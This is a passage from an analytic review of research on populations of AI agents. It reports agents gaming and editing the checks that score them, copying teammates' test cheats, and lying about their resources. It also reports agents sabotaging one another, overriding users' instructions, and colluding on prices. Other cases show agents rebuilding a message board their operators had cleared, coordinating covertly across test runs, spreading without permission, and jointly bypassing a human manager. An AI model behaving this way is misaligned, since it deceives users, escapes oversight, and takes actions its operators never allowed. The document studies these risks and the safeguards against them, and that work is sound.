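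Repeated rounds made warriors more general. In 96 runs with different starting opponents, later warriors did better against human-written programs they had never faced. Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics across many runs. Kumar and colleagues also measured code similarity rather crudely, using a model that turns text into numbers. Still, people who compared only source code could miss the convergence in behaviour.

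When each new warrior faced only the previous winner, the runs contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Keeping up to ten earlier winners as opponents cut the number of cycles by 77%.

Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* presents the game as a safe place to study how AI systems might compete in areas such as cybersecurity. Copying itself during a battle can help a warrior survive, but the game is still quite different from an ecosystem because the search program decides which warriors leave descendants.

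### Agents that had to earn their offspring

Spore.fun, which began in December 2024, let a market decide which agents reproduced. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed its agents for several months. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on the social network X and used the proceeds to pay for computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent automatically produced offspring with slightly altered behavioural parameters. Agents that failed to reach the threshold in time were supposed to shut themselves down.

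The first agent had two offspring, called Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members. The average number of offspring per agent therefore rose from 2 to 3, then fell to 0.67, 0.25 and finally zero. By May 2025 only the original agent was still alive.

Trading bots did much of the damage by watching the wallets that paid for new launches and buying up an offspring's tokens before ordinary buyers could, which wiped out one early generation. The project's developers responded with a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, and later with a random launch procedure that abandoned any token attracting suspicious purchases. Hu and Rong describe this as a co-evolutionary arms race and compare it to Tierra. But people wrote these defences, whereas resistance to parasites in Tierra arose by mutation and selection among the programs.

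Some differences between Spore.fun's agents arose without anyone designing them. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after two weeks of separate experience Adam rejected a proposal to let the community help design its offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Because the agents had memory, hostile users could also get one to repeat an insult by posting it many times. Spore.fun produced only 13 offspring, too few to show which traits the market favoured.

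### Breeding or natural selection

Dan Hendrycks expects competition between AI developers to favour selfish systems, whatever individual developers want. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not go that far, but they see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards evolution in an open ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that the machine's agents reproduce according to how well they do on tests that people chose, so the process is a form of breeding.

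| System | What decides success | What controls reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests chosen by researchers | A fixed search program |
| Digital Red Queen | A survival rule chosen by researchers, applied against earlier winners | A fixed search program |
| Spore.fun | Token buyers, with a threshold set by developers | An automatic rule, with an off switch held by developers |

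Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine's design, since the agents cannot edit the program that picks parents. But the researchers did not get the trait they were testing for, even though they chose the test. Unlike a sheep, which cannot alter the farmer's scales, agent 114 altered the log that its score depended on. Boudry also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. But a chess program only chooses moves and cannot access the record of who won, so it is weak evidence about agents that can edit how they are measured.

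The declines in *Your Agent May Misevolve* do not fit Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness well either. The agents became more willing to carry out harmful requests, which is closer to excessive obedience. Careless breeding is a better explanation, because selecting for one trait can also produce another that nobody wanted. Dog breeders who selected for flat faces, for example, also got dogs with breathing problems.

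Researchers also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that users, platforms and attackers may favour traits that the original developer tried to remove. Boudry compares these selectors to the many farmers who bred medieval crops, and expects their different preferences to make a single selfish type of AI less likely. Digital Red Queen gives some reason to doubt this, because warriors that faced different opponents developed similar behaviour. But all the runs used the same survival rule, so the result does not show what would happen if the selectors wanted different things.

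If developers are in effect breeders, they can respond to an unwanted trait by changing the test, and the trait should become rarer in later versions. If competition is in control, the trait should persist as long as it gives a competitive advantage, even if every developer dislikes it. Boudry cites evidence that newer models score better on alignment tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. Both can be true, but as models get better at cheating, a better test score becomes weaker evidence that the trait has gone.

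The two sides are much closer on agents that reproduce without human supervision. Boudry thinks such agents will probably emerge at some point, and agrees that incomplete attempts to remove them would favour the ones hardest to remove. He expects a contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

### Parasitism without evolution

A capable agent may not need evolution to become a parasite. If it can work out that using another agent's budget or sabotaging a rival's work would help with its task, it can do either at the first opportunity and stop when the tactic no longer helps. On this view, the agent's goals and reasoning matter more than its ancestry, and results from Tierra may be a poor guide to its behavior.

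Agent 114 partly supports the objection, because a language model wrote, in a single step, the edit that defeated the check. But reasoning explains only where a change came from. Whether the change spreads depends on what later agents inherit and how the system picks parents.

A simple calculation separates these effects. Suppose no agent cheats at first, and in each generation 5% of the children of honest parents start to cheat.

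| What happens next | Cheats after 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing passes on, and every agent decides afresh | 5% | 5% |
| Children inherit cheating, and parents are chosen at random | 23% | 40% |
| Children inherit cheating, and cheats are twice as likely to become parents | 66% | 99% |

Researchers could run three versions of an experiment with a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine. The first would build every child from the original code, the second would ignore scores when picking parents, and the third would use scores to pick them. If cheating were equally common in all three, the main cause would be reasoning in each new agent. Selection would be the main cause if cheating grew only in the third version.

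The explanations also differ on what happens after a repair. Suppose the developers restore the markers and make them impossible to remove. An agent that cheats by reasoning may immediately look for another way to cheat, so a better model could make the problem worse within a single generation. An inherited trick that no longer works gives the agents that carry it no advantage, but it can remain in the code until someone removes it or a better variant displaces it.

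Screening agents for bad intentions would help against deliberate parasitism if it worked, but it would do little against selection, which can favour an agent with harmless aims if one of its habits happens to spread. For example, the agents that passed on the short testing rule were only trying to finish their work.

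## How behaviour spreads and conflicts escalate in shared workspaces

Agents can also change one another without editing instructions or code. In a shared workspace, seeing what others have done can be enough to change what an agent does next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this effect in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

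### Copying a teammate's cheat

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. The test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

Agents in teams also had a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Honest solutions could not pass these tests, so the check rewarded code that broke the instructions.

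| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

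All these agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but the rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

The 94% and 4% figures come from live teams and may exaggerate the contrast. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, and teams with a cheat in their record may have had more of the easy ones. Vaid therefore also varied the record directly. The effect was still large, but its size depended on the model. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one. The same change raised the share for gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%.

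Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models. In another study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating can be likely in a team even when each agent rarely cheats on its own. If each agent independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one does is 25% in a team of four and 69% in a team of 16. Once the check accepts that cheat, most of the team may cheat too.

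An "accepted" label seems to work partly as permission. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was recorded as accepted than when it was recorded as rejected or had no label, and they often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning. But seeing a cheat also shows agents how to do it. Single agents cheated in 12 of 60 cases when they saw a working cheat from no named source, compared with 4 of 60 when they didn't. Most agents also copied a teammate's cheat even when it was automatically labelled "rejected".

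A reviewer can reject cheats without stopping other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, and 82% when it was labelled accepted. In another experiment, with one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

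Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheats also spread when nobody plants them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm in which one agent found a cheat by itself and others picked it up from a shared library of accepted work.

### Spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw only the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest work, and the other 191 were free to choose.

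On one programming problem, the share of these agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none.

Not all of this cheating was contagious. The planted cheater had six neighbours, so at first it could have directly influenced only about 3% of the free agents, yet 11% cheated. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest work fail, without seeing anyone cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

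The gap between 44% and 2% probably also overstates how much a cheating neighbour influences an agent. Vaid chose where to put the first cheater, but later cheating neighbours were most common in networks where other conditions, such as the lack of warnings, already favoured cheating. On the other problem used in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated despite the planted cheater, so the same model does not always copy cheating.

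### Conventions and committed minorities

Cheating helped agents pass the test, but groups can also settle on a behaviour that has no advantage over the alternatives. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) demonstrated this with a naming game. The game repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five games and did not know that they belonged to a larger group.

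The populations nevertheless settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The winning letter was partly predictable, even when individual agents had no detectable preference. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with chance. They almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

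By the third game, agents chose M about 56% of the time because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, they chose M next in 85% of cases, but with the letters reversed they chose Q in only 45%. Repeated games amplified this asymmetry until whole populations favoured M. The change was therefore partly due to selection, though it might look like neutral drift between equivalent letters. Testing agents without any history would not have revealed this.

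Once a population had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added a committed minority that always played the other one. The share needed to convert everybody ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already established. The lowest share was for Llama 3 in populations of 48, where one committed agent was enough. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

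An operator therefore cannot assume that a fixed majority of well-behaved agents is safe. But these thresholds may not apply to values, because an agent loses nothing by changing from Q to M, while its training may give it reasons to keep a safety rule.

A convention can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a market game in which three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

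### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Some tasks give agents no common interest like the one sellers have in a high price. Anthropic had three agents running on the same model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. They worked on the same machine for four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models.

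The agents were each trying to finish an ordinary task, but they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other, although nobody had told them to attack anything. For example, they stopped competing programs and cut off access, and some disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
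- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a resolution.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on at the end.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

In some episodes with Mythos models that ended in a truce, one agent first locked out the others and later reversed this. In many successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, they held a contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust looked for a contest that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. The contests ended the fighting, but the agents made a decision that belonged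 to their users.

The experiment covers only one kind of conflict and only Claude models, but it shows that harmful behaviour can escalate without a malicious agent, a self-copying text or many generations of selection. An operator who knew that the tasks were incompatible could have prevented the conflict.

### Claude agents in a mixed society

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, studied much longer interactions in a simulated town where agents could talk, trade, vote and make laws, but also steal, fight and burn down buildings. It compared five versions of the town over 15 days. Each started with ten agents and the same rules against crime. Four versions each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

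| Model | Rule-breaking actions in its own world | In the mixed world | Agents alive at the end in its own world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 |

*EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary, says that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed world and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. But the detailed record shows that one of the two Claude agents there broke no rules, and the other, Kade, broke them only three times in 4,122 actions.

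All three of Kade's offences came on the tenth day, when it threatened a Gemini agent once and stole from it twice. That agent had twice burned down Kade's home and the public library, so the offences look more like retaliation than a sign that Kade had adopted a general norm that crime is acceptable. Thefts from agents that had done Kade no harm would be evidence of such a norm.

Grok agents changed the most, and in the other direction, breaking the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed world as among themselves. Retaliation could help explain this too. In the Grok-only world, attacks led to counterattacks within the first day, and mixing the models may have interrupted these cycles.

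The Claude world was peaceful, but it had more confirmed deceptions than any other world. Akkil and colleagues found 18 by checking agents' statements against the town's accounts. In almost all of them, an agent falsely claimed to have run out of credits.

Emergence AI ran each version several times and found the same broad pattern, but the figures come from one run of each, so we can't tell from them how much the rates vary. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents and found large differences between runs with identical rules. A few offences by one Claude agent are therefore weak evidence of how Claude agents usually behave alongside agents built on other models.

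### Value drift or a response to context?

If a population's values are defined as what its choices favour on fixed tests, the measured values depend on what the agents can see during the test. Vaid examined this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

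When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence therefore seems to disappear when the conversation isn't passed on. There may have been no lasting effect, since with 168 agents in each group, the standard error of that seven-point difference is about five points.

The other experiments broadly fit this. Kade committed no further offences after its retaliation, although the simulation ran for several more days. In the naming game, each agent knew the convention from its memory of five games. Erasing those memories would erase the convention, though a new population might well settle on the same letter again.

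For a single agent, the change looks mostly like a passing response to context. A population can still drift if its workspace lasts longer than its agents. Suppose operators replace every agent each morning but keep a record that contains accepted cheats. The new agents read it and many of them cheat, as their predecessors did. Testing any one of them in an empty workspace would reveal nothing wrong, because the tendency to cheat depends on the record.

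The change could also become permanent if developers train later models on the accepted work. Vaid leaves open whether that would happen.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that clearing the workspace may not always remove an influence of this kind. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents attacking another company's systems cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue, and that agents rebuilt their shared message board after OpenAI had cleared it. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted agents that were inclined to cheat as much as it persuaded others. If so, clearing it would not remove their reason for rebuilding it.

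## Properties that would keep a population stable

OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had cleared it, so a population can keep returning to a state that its operators want to end. Operators would like good values to be equally hard to dislodge. Stability of this sort can mean three things:

- **Bounded values:** the population's measured values stay within a range that the operators have chosen.
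- **Resistance to invasion:** a harmful variant that starts in one or a few agents cannot spread to the rest.
- **Recovery:** after a disturbance, such as a bad update or an attack, the population returns to its earlier state.

A population can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose one agent in 1,000 starts to skip tests, and the number doubles every round. After three rounds only 0.8% of agents skip tests, so the average has barely changed, but the population has already failed to resist invasion. Recovery also depends on the size of the disturbance. In the naming game, a population could recover when a few agents used the wrong letter, but a large enough committed minority converted everyone.

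A harmful agent can also do damage without spreading anything. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes a group of agents that had to schedule a meeting. One agent replied promptly but kept making excuses for why its user could not attend. It often delayed the meeting beyond the requested week, because the task did not specify how many participants were enough or who could postpone.

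### A pull towards a reference copy

A simple model shows what bounded values require. Let *x* be the distance between the population's average value and a reference copy that the operators have approved. In each round,

new *x* = (1 − *k*) *x* + *s* + *e z*.

Here *s* is a steady bias, for example from selection, and *e* is the size of the random changes. Each round, *z* is drawn from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pull *k* is the share of the distance that the operators remove each round. If they replace a random 10% of agents with fresh copies of the reference every round, *k* is 0.1.

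In the long run, the average shift is *s*/*k* and the standard deviation is *e*/√(*k*(2 − *k*)). The table uses *s* = 0.01 and *e* = 0.02.

| What the operators do | Average shift after 100 rounds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*k* = 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Pull towards a fixed reference (*k* = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| The same pull, but the current population becomes the new reference every 50 rounds | 0.20 | 0.065 |

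Without a pull, the bias matters more the longer the population runs, because its effect grows with the number of rounds, while the effect of chance grows only with the square root of that number. A pull limits how far the bias can carry the population but does not remove the bias. If selection became three times as strong, the population would settle at 0.30 instead of 0.10.

The pull also helps the population recover from disturbances. With *k* = 0.1, a disturbance shrinks by half in about seven rounds, whereas with *k* = 0 it never fades.

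Updating the reference removes much of this protection. The third row looks almost as good as the second after 100 rounds, but its shift keeps growing and reaches about 1.0 after 500. Roe and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern, since traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original weights.

A pull of fixed strength can still fail if the bias grows as the population moves, which might happen when models judge one another and their standards shift too. If the population has deviated by *x*, and each round the bias adds 0.15*x* while the pull removes 0.1*x*, the deviation grows by 5% per round. The pull has to be stronger than this feedback, and operators may not know how strong the feedback is.

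### Limiting what can spread

Operators could protect instruction files such as SOUL.md from edits by other agents and by the agent itself. Agents were about three times as likely to pass on a mind virus from SOUL.md as from another file, so keeping mind viruses out of SOUL.md should help. The protection would have to cover an agent's own edits because, in the chain experiment, no agent could write to another's SOUL.md, and infected agents spread the virus by persuading others to edit their own files.

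Software would have to enforce any rule against changing protected components, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to change something, as agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The drawback is that useful fixes to those components must wait until a person approves them.

Separate compartments limit how many agents a bad text can reach, although in the simulations of RNA parasites the benefit depended on how much traffic remained between them. Agents may also find unplanned routes between compartments. According to Anderson, OpenAI's agents built their message board out of filenames in an internal package manager. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

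How much a population loses by keeping its agents separate depends on the task. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents that worked separately found 21 on about a quarter of the computing budget. About half of the vulnerabilities the team found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient, so separation did little harm there. But the two sets had only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so using either method alone would have missed many.

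Agents are less likely to all fail together if they run on different models. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents ran on the same model, and 18 of them independently chose the same name for their code branch. In another, agents flooded a shared system with 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted only 117.

Using a variety of models can also stop a text from spreading if enough of the agents run on models that resist it. But the text can keep spreading among susceptible agents if they mostly work with each other. Operators also have more models to test, and each may be susceptible to something that the others resist.

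Warnings are easy to add, and one paragraph was enough to stop the action texts among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. But agents that become more suspicious may also ignore another agent that is right. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents in which the shared facts pointed to the wrong choice and facts known to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A general warning to distrust others could make groups less accurate, so a narrow warning about requests to pass something on seems safer.

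A few agents with better instructions may not be enough to correct a group. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), two of ten agents received an extra instruction meant to draw attention to individuals. The behaviour did not spread to the other eight, and the two agents scored much worse on the study's measure of pathology.

### An early test of self-protection

An earlier idea was that agents could develop their own defences. In *Evolving AI Collectives to Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) let ten agents running on Claude 2.1 socialise for 30 rounds. The agents chose whom to talk to and gradually formed small groups.

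Some of them then played a game in which two players each had $100 and could put any amount into a shared pot. The pot grew by 30%, and the players split it equally. A player got back only 65 cents of each dollar they put in, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, although the two together earned the most if both gave everything. The researchers added a malicious player that never contributed and followed its influence along a line of agents.

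| Average contribution | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversations: agent that met the malicious player | $72.50 | $34 |
| No earlier conversations: next agent in line | $80 | $27 |
| First group that had socialised: agent that met the malicious player | $100 | $79.75 |
| Second group that had socialised: agent that met the malicious player | $100 | $86.75 |

In the groups that had socialised, the next agent in line did not reduce its contribution. Lai and colleagues concluded that free interaction may protect a group against this kind of "poisoning".

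The experiment is weak evidence for that general claim because it followed only two groups of three agents from a single simulated party and did not compare them with agents that had read an equally long and friendly text. Polite language remaining in the context could explain the result without any shared norm. Lai and colleagues also warn that betrayal by a trusted member could do more damage than an attack by an outsider. Later experiments with mind viruses and copied cheats found that interaction can spread bad behaviour too.

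### Preserving and restoring values

Exact copying prevents copying errors but not selection. If the model's entire bias of 0.01 per round comes from some variants being copied more often than others, the average still shifts by 1.0 in 100 rounds. Exact copying also preserves harmful texts and prevents improvements.

Resets can limit drift even without a continuous pull. If operators return the whole population to the reference every ten rounds, the average shift never exceeds 0.10. Each reset also erases anything useful the agents have learned since the last one, unless somebody has reviewed and saved it.

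A reset has to include every place where the unwanted behaviour could survive, because a ring of files can regrow from one member. Partial resets may even favour the most persistent behaviour. Anderson makes this argument about groups of misaligned agents and notes that OpenAI cleared the original message board without having noticed it. Even an accidental reset can therefore select for persistent behaviour.

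Tests of values can oppose selection directly if developers apply them every time they choose which agents to copy. Suppose a harmful variant would leave *w* descendants for each one that a safe agent leaves. A test rejects the harmful variant with probability *d* and a safe agent, by mistake, with probability *f*. The harmful variant becomes rarer if

*w* (1 − *d*) < 1 − *f*.

With *w* = 1.1 and no safe agents rejected by mistake, the test only has to catch a little over 9% of harmful variants. With *w* = 2, it has to catch more than half. If the test also rejects 20% of safe agents, the requirement for *w* = 1.1 rises to about 27%. An imperfect test can be useful if developers repeat it in every generation, although each repetition uses computing time and discards some good agents.

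The calculation assumes that all harmful variants are equally easy to catch, but Agent 114's altered log made the check useless. A variant that the test never detects has *d* = 0 and becomes more common as the test removes its competitors. Developers would therefore need to vary the tests and keep the agents from changing how the tests work. Likewise, in Eicher's simulations, better evaluators helped most when the tests also changed.

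Most of the evidence for these measures comes from simulations or short interactions between agents. It does not show how well the measures would work together in a long-lived population whose members modify each other.

### Approving only changes with a proof

A stricter approach is to accept a change only after proving that it is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that applies this rule to changes in its own code. The program starts with a problem-solving method, a proof searcher, and axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes.

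The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Once it finds both, the machine makes the change, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would allow the search to continue, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. In this sense, each accepted change is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

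The Gödel machine's guarantee depends on the quality of its axioms. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, a proven improvement can still be harmful. The machine also has to ignore useful changes that it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time to search for proofs. Nobody has axioms that describe how a language model with billions of weights will behave in an office or on the internet, which helps explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs.

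Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified another difficulty in their 2013 work on "tiling" agents. A property tiles if agents that have it keep it in themselves and in their successors, as a tile pattern repeats across a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it would like to prove

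"if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".

Löb's theorem is an obstacle. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. For example, if T could prove that any T-proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, T would also prove 0 = 1 and be useless. Likewise, the agent can trust its successor's proof that a particular action is safe only if it can already prove this itself. It would have to check all the successor's future decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

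The agent could give its successor a weaker formal system, which T can prove trustworthy. But each successor would have to do the same, and after enough generations the system would be too weak to prove anything useful.

Researchers have proposed ways around the obstacle from Löb's theorem. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that basic tiling works if an agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids the obstacle by using agents that reason with probabilities.

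In Demski and colleagues' simplest result, the agent chooses a complete policy, meaning an action for every situation it might face. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They present their results as sketches and find this one unsatisfying, because a realistic agent cannot plan every action at once. A version for agents that decide one action at a time also requires the assumption that the agent's separate decisions do not work against each other.

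### When agents approve each other's edits

In a population of agents, payoffs may depend on more than outward behaviour. Suppose a reviewer gives extra permissions to agents whose instruction files contain a certain sentence. An agent without the sentence can then gain by adding it, even if its behaviour stays the same. The simplest tiling result assumes that payoffs depend only on behaviour, which is false when agents reward one another for what their files contain.

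Löb's theorem can also make approval too easy. Critch (2016) proved a version for agents with limited computing resources and used it to explain robust cooperation. In a simplified version, two agents can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The formal system can therefore prove "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, so each agent finds a proof and cooperates.

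The same reasoning applies to two agents that approve each other's edits whenever they can prove that the other will approve theirs. Both edits go through without either agent checking whether the edits are safe. Mutual approval is useful only if each reviewer must also examine the edit.

Even honest review can become less reliable if the edits change the reviewers. In a hypothetical population, each agent proposes one change to itself per round, and a randomly chosen agent reviews it. One in 100 changes would make the agent lax, meaning that it approves every change it reviews. Careful reviewers miss 5% of these changes, and lax agents stay lax.

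At first only one agent in 2,000 becomes lax per round. But every lax agent also lets harmful changes through, and after about 300 rounds half of the population is lax. If separate reviewers that nobody can edit checked the changes instead, with the same 5% error rate, only about 14% would be lax by then.

A second reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 5% of harmful edits and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.25%, but two agents running the same model with the same context might miss the same 5%. Anderson therefore recommends drawing monitors from different model families where possible.

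### Why size matters

A group of agents can also pass every test and become dangerous only when it grows. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled agents that break into computers and start additional agents without permission. In each interval, *N* agents make a joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds on average *k*′ new agents for every existing one, and a fraction *m* of the agents disappears, for example because operators shut them down. The population grows if

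*k*′ *p*(*N*) > *m*.

With *k*′ = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, an attempt has to succeed more than 20% of the time. If agents worked independently, their chance of success would not depend on *N*, so either every population would grow or none would. Collaboration changes this because larger groups can explore more approaches and share what they find. In Crawley and Tanaka's example,

*p*(*N*) = 1 − 0.9 × (*N*/16)^(−0.035).

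| Number of agents | Chance of success | Change in population per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | −5% |
| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | +1% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +4% |

A developer who tested 16 agents would see the group shrink, but a group of 1,000 of the same agents would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. A population of AI agents may therefore resist invasion by one harmful agent but not by a thousand.

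Anderson points out that agents on the same model can fail together when they meet the same feature of a shared environment. If 500 agents turned harmful at once, they would start above the threshold below which a harmful population shrinks. This is another argument for varied models and separate compartments.

The figure of 463 is only an illustration. It depends heavily on the exponent, 0.035, which describes how much agents gain from collaboration. Crawley and Tanaka fitted exponents between 0.025 and 0.069 to OpenAI's published results on a software security test. With the other numbers unchanged, these would give thresholds from about 90 to 1,800 agents. Each fit used only three group sizes, the largest with 16 agents, and starting new agents was not part of the test. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem.

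The model also assumes that computing resources do not run out and that larger groups are no easier to detect. If coordination becomes harder as groups grow, there may be an upper limit too. In one version of the model, only populations between about 760 and 2,610 agents grow. Because of these uncertainties, Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually.

### Agents that accept oversight alone but not together

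Operators can restore a population only if its agents let them. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to oversee, change or stop it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if every member is corrigible.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. An agent can launch its campaign, wait for a manager's decision, or scrap it. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses badly. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other campaign to lose 0.48. If both run, they share a budget, so the total is 40% of the first campaign's result plus 60% of the second's.

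The table gives the first agent's expected payoffs.

| First agent's choice | Second agent scraps its campaign | Second agent waits | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Wait | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

If one agent has scrapped its campaign, the other prefers to wait, so each agent is corrigible by itself. But if the second agent waits or launches, the first does better by launching, because waiting would let the manager run only the second agent's campaign, which the first expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second prefers to launch too (0.10 against 0.03 for waiting). The only stable outcome is that both bypass the manager.

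The agents started out barely corrigible. In this model, a single agent waits if the size of its expected payoff is at most σ²/2β, where σ is its uncertainty about the payoff and β measures how erratically the human chooses. Both are 1 here, so the limit is 0.5, and the agents' expected payoff of 0.48 is just below it. Agents that were more uncertain about the payoff would have more reason to defer.

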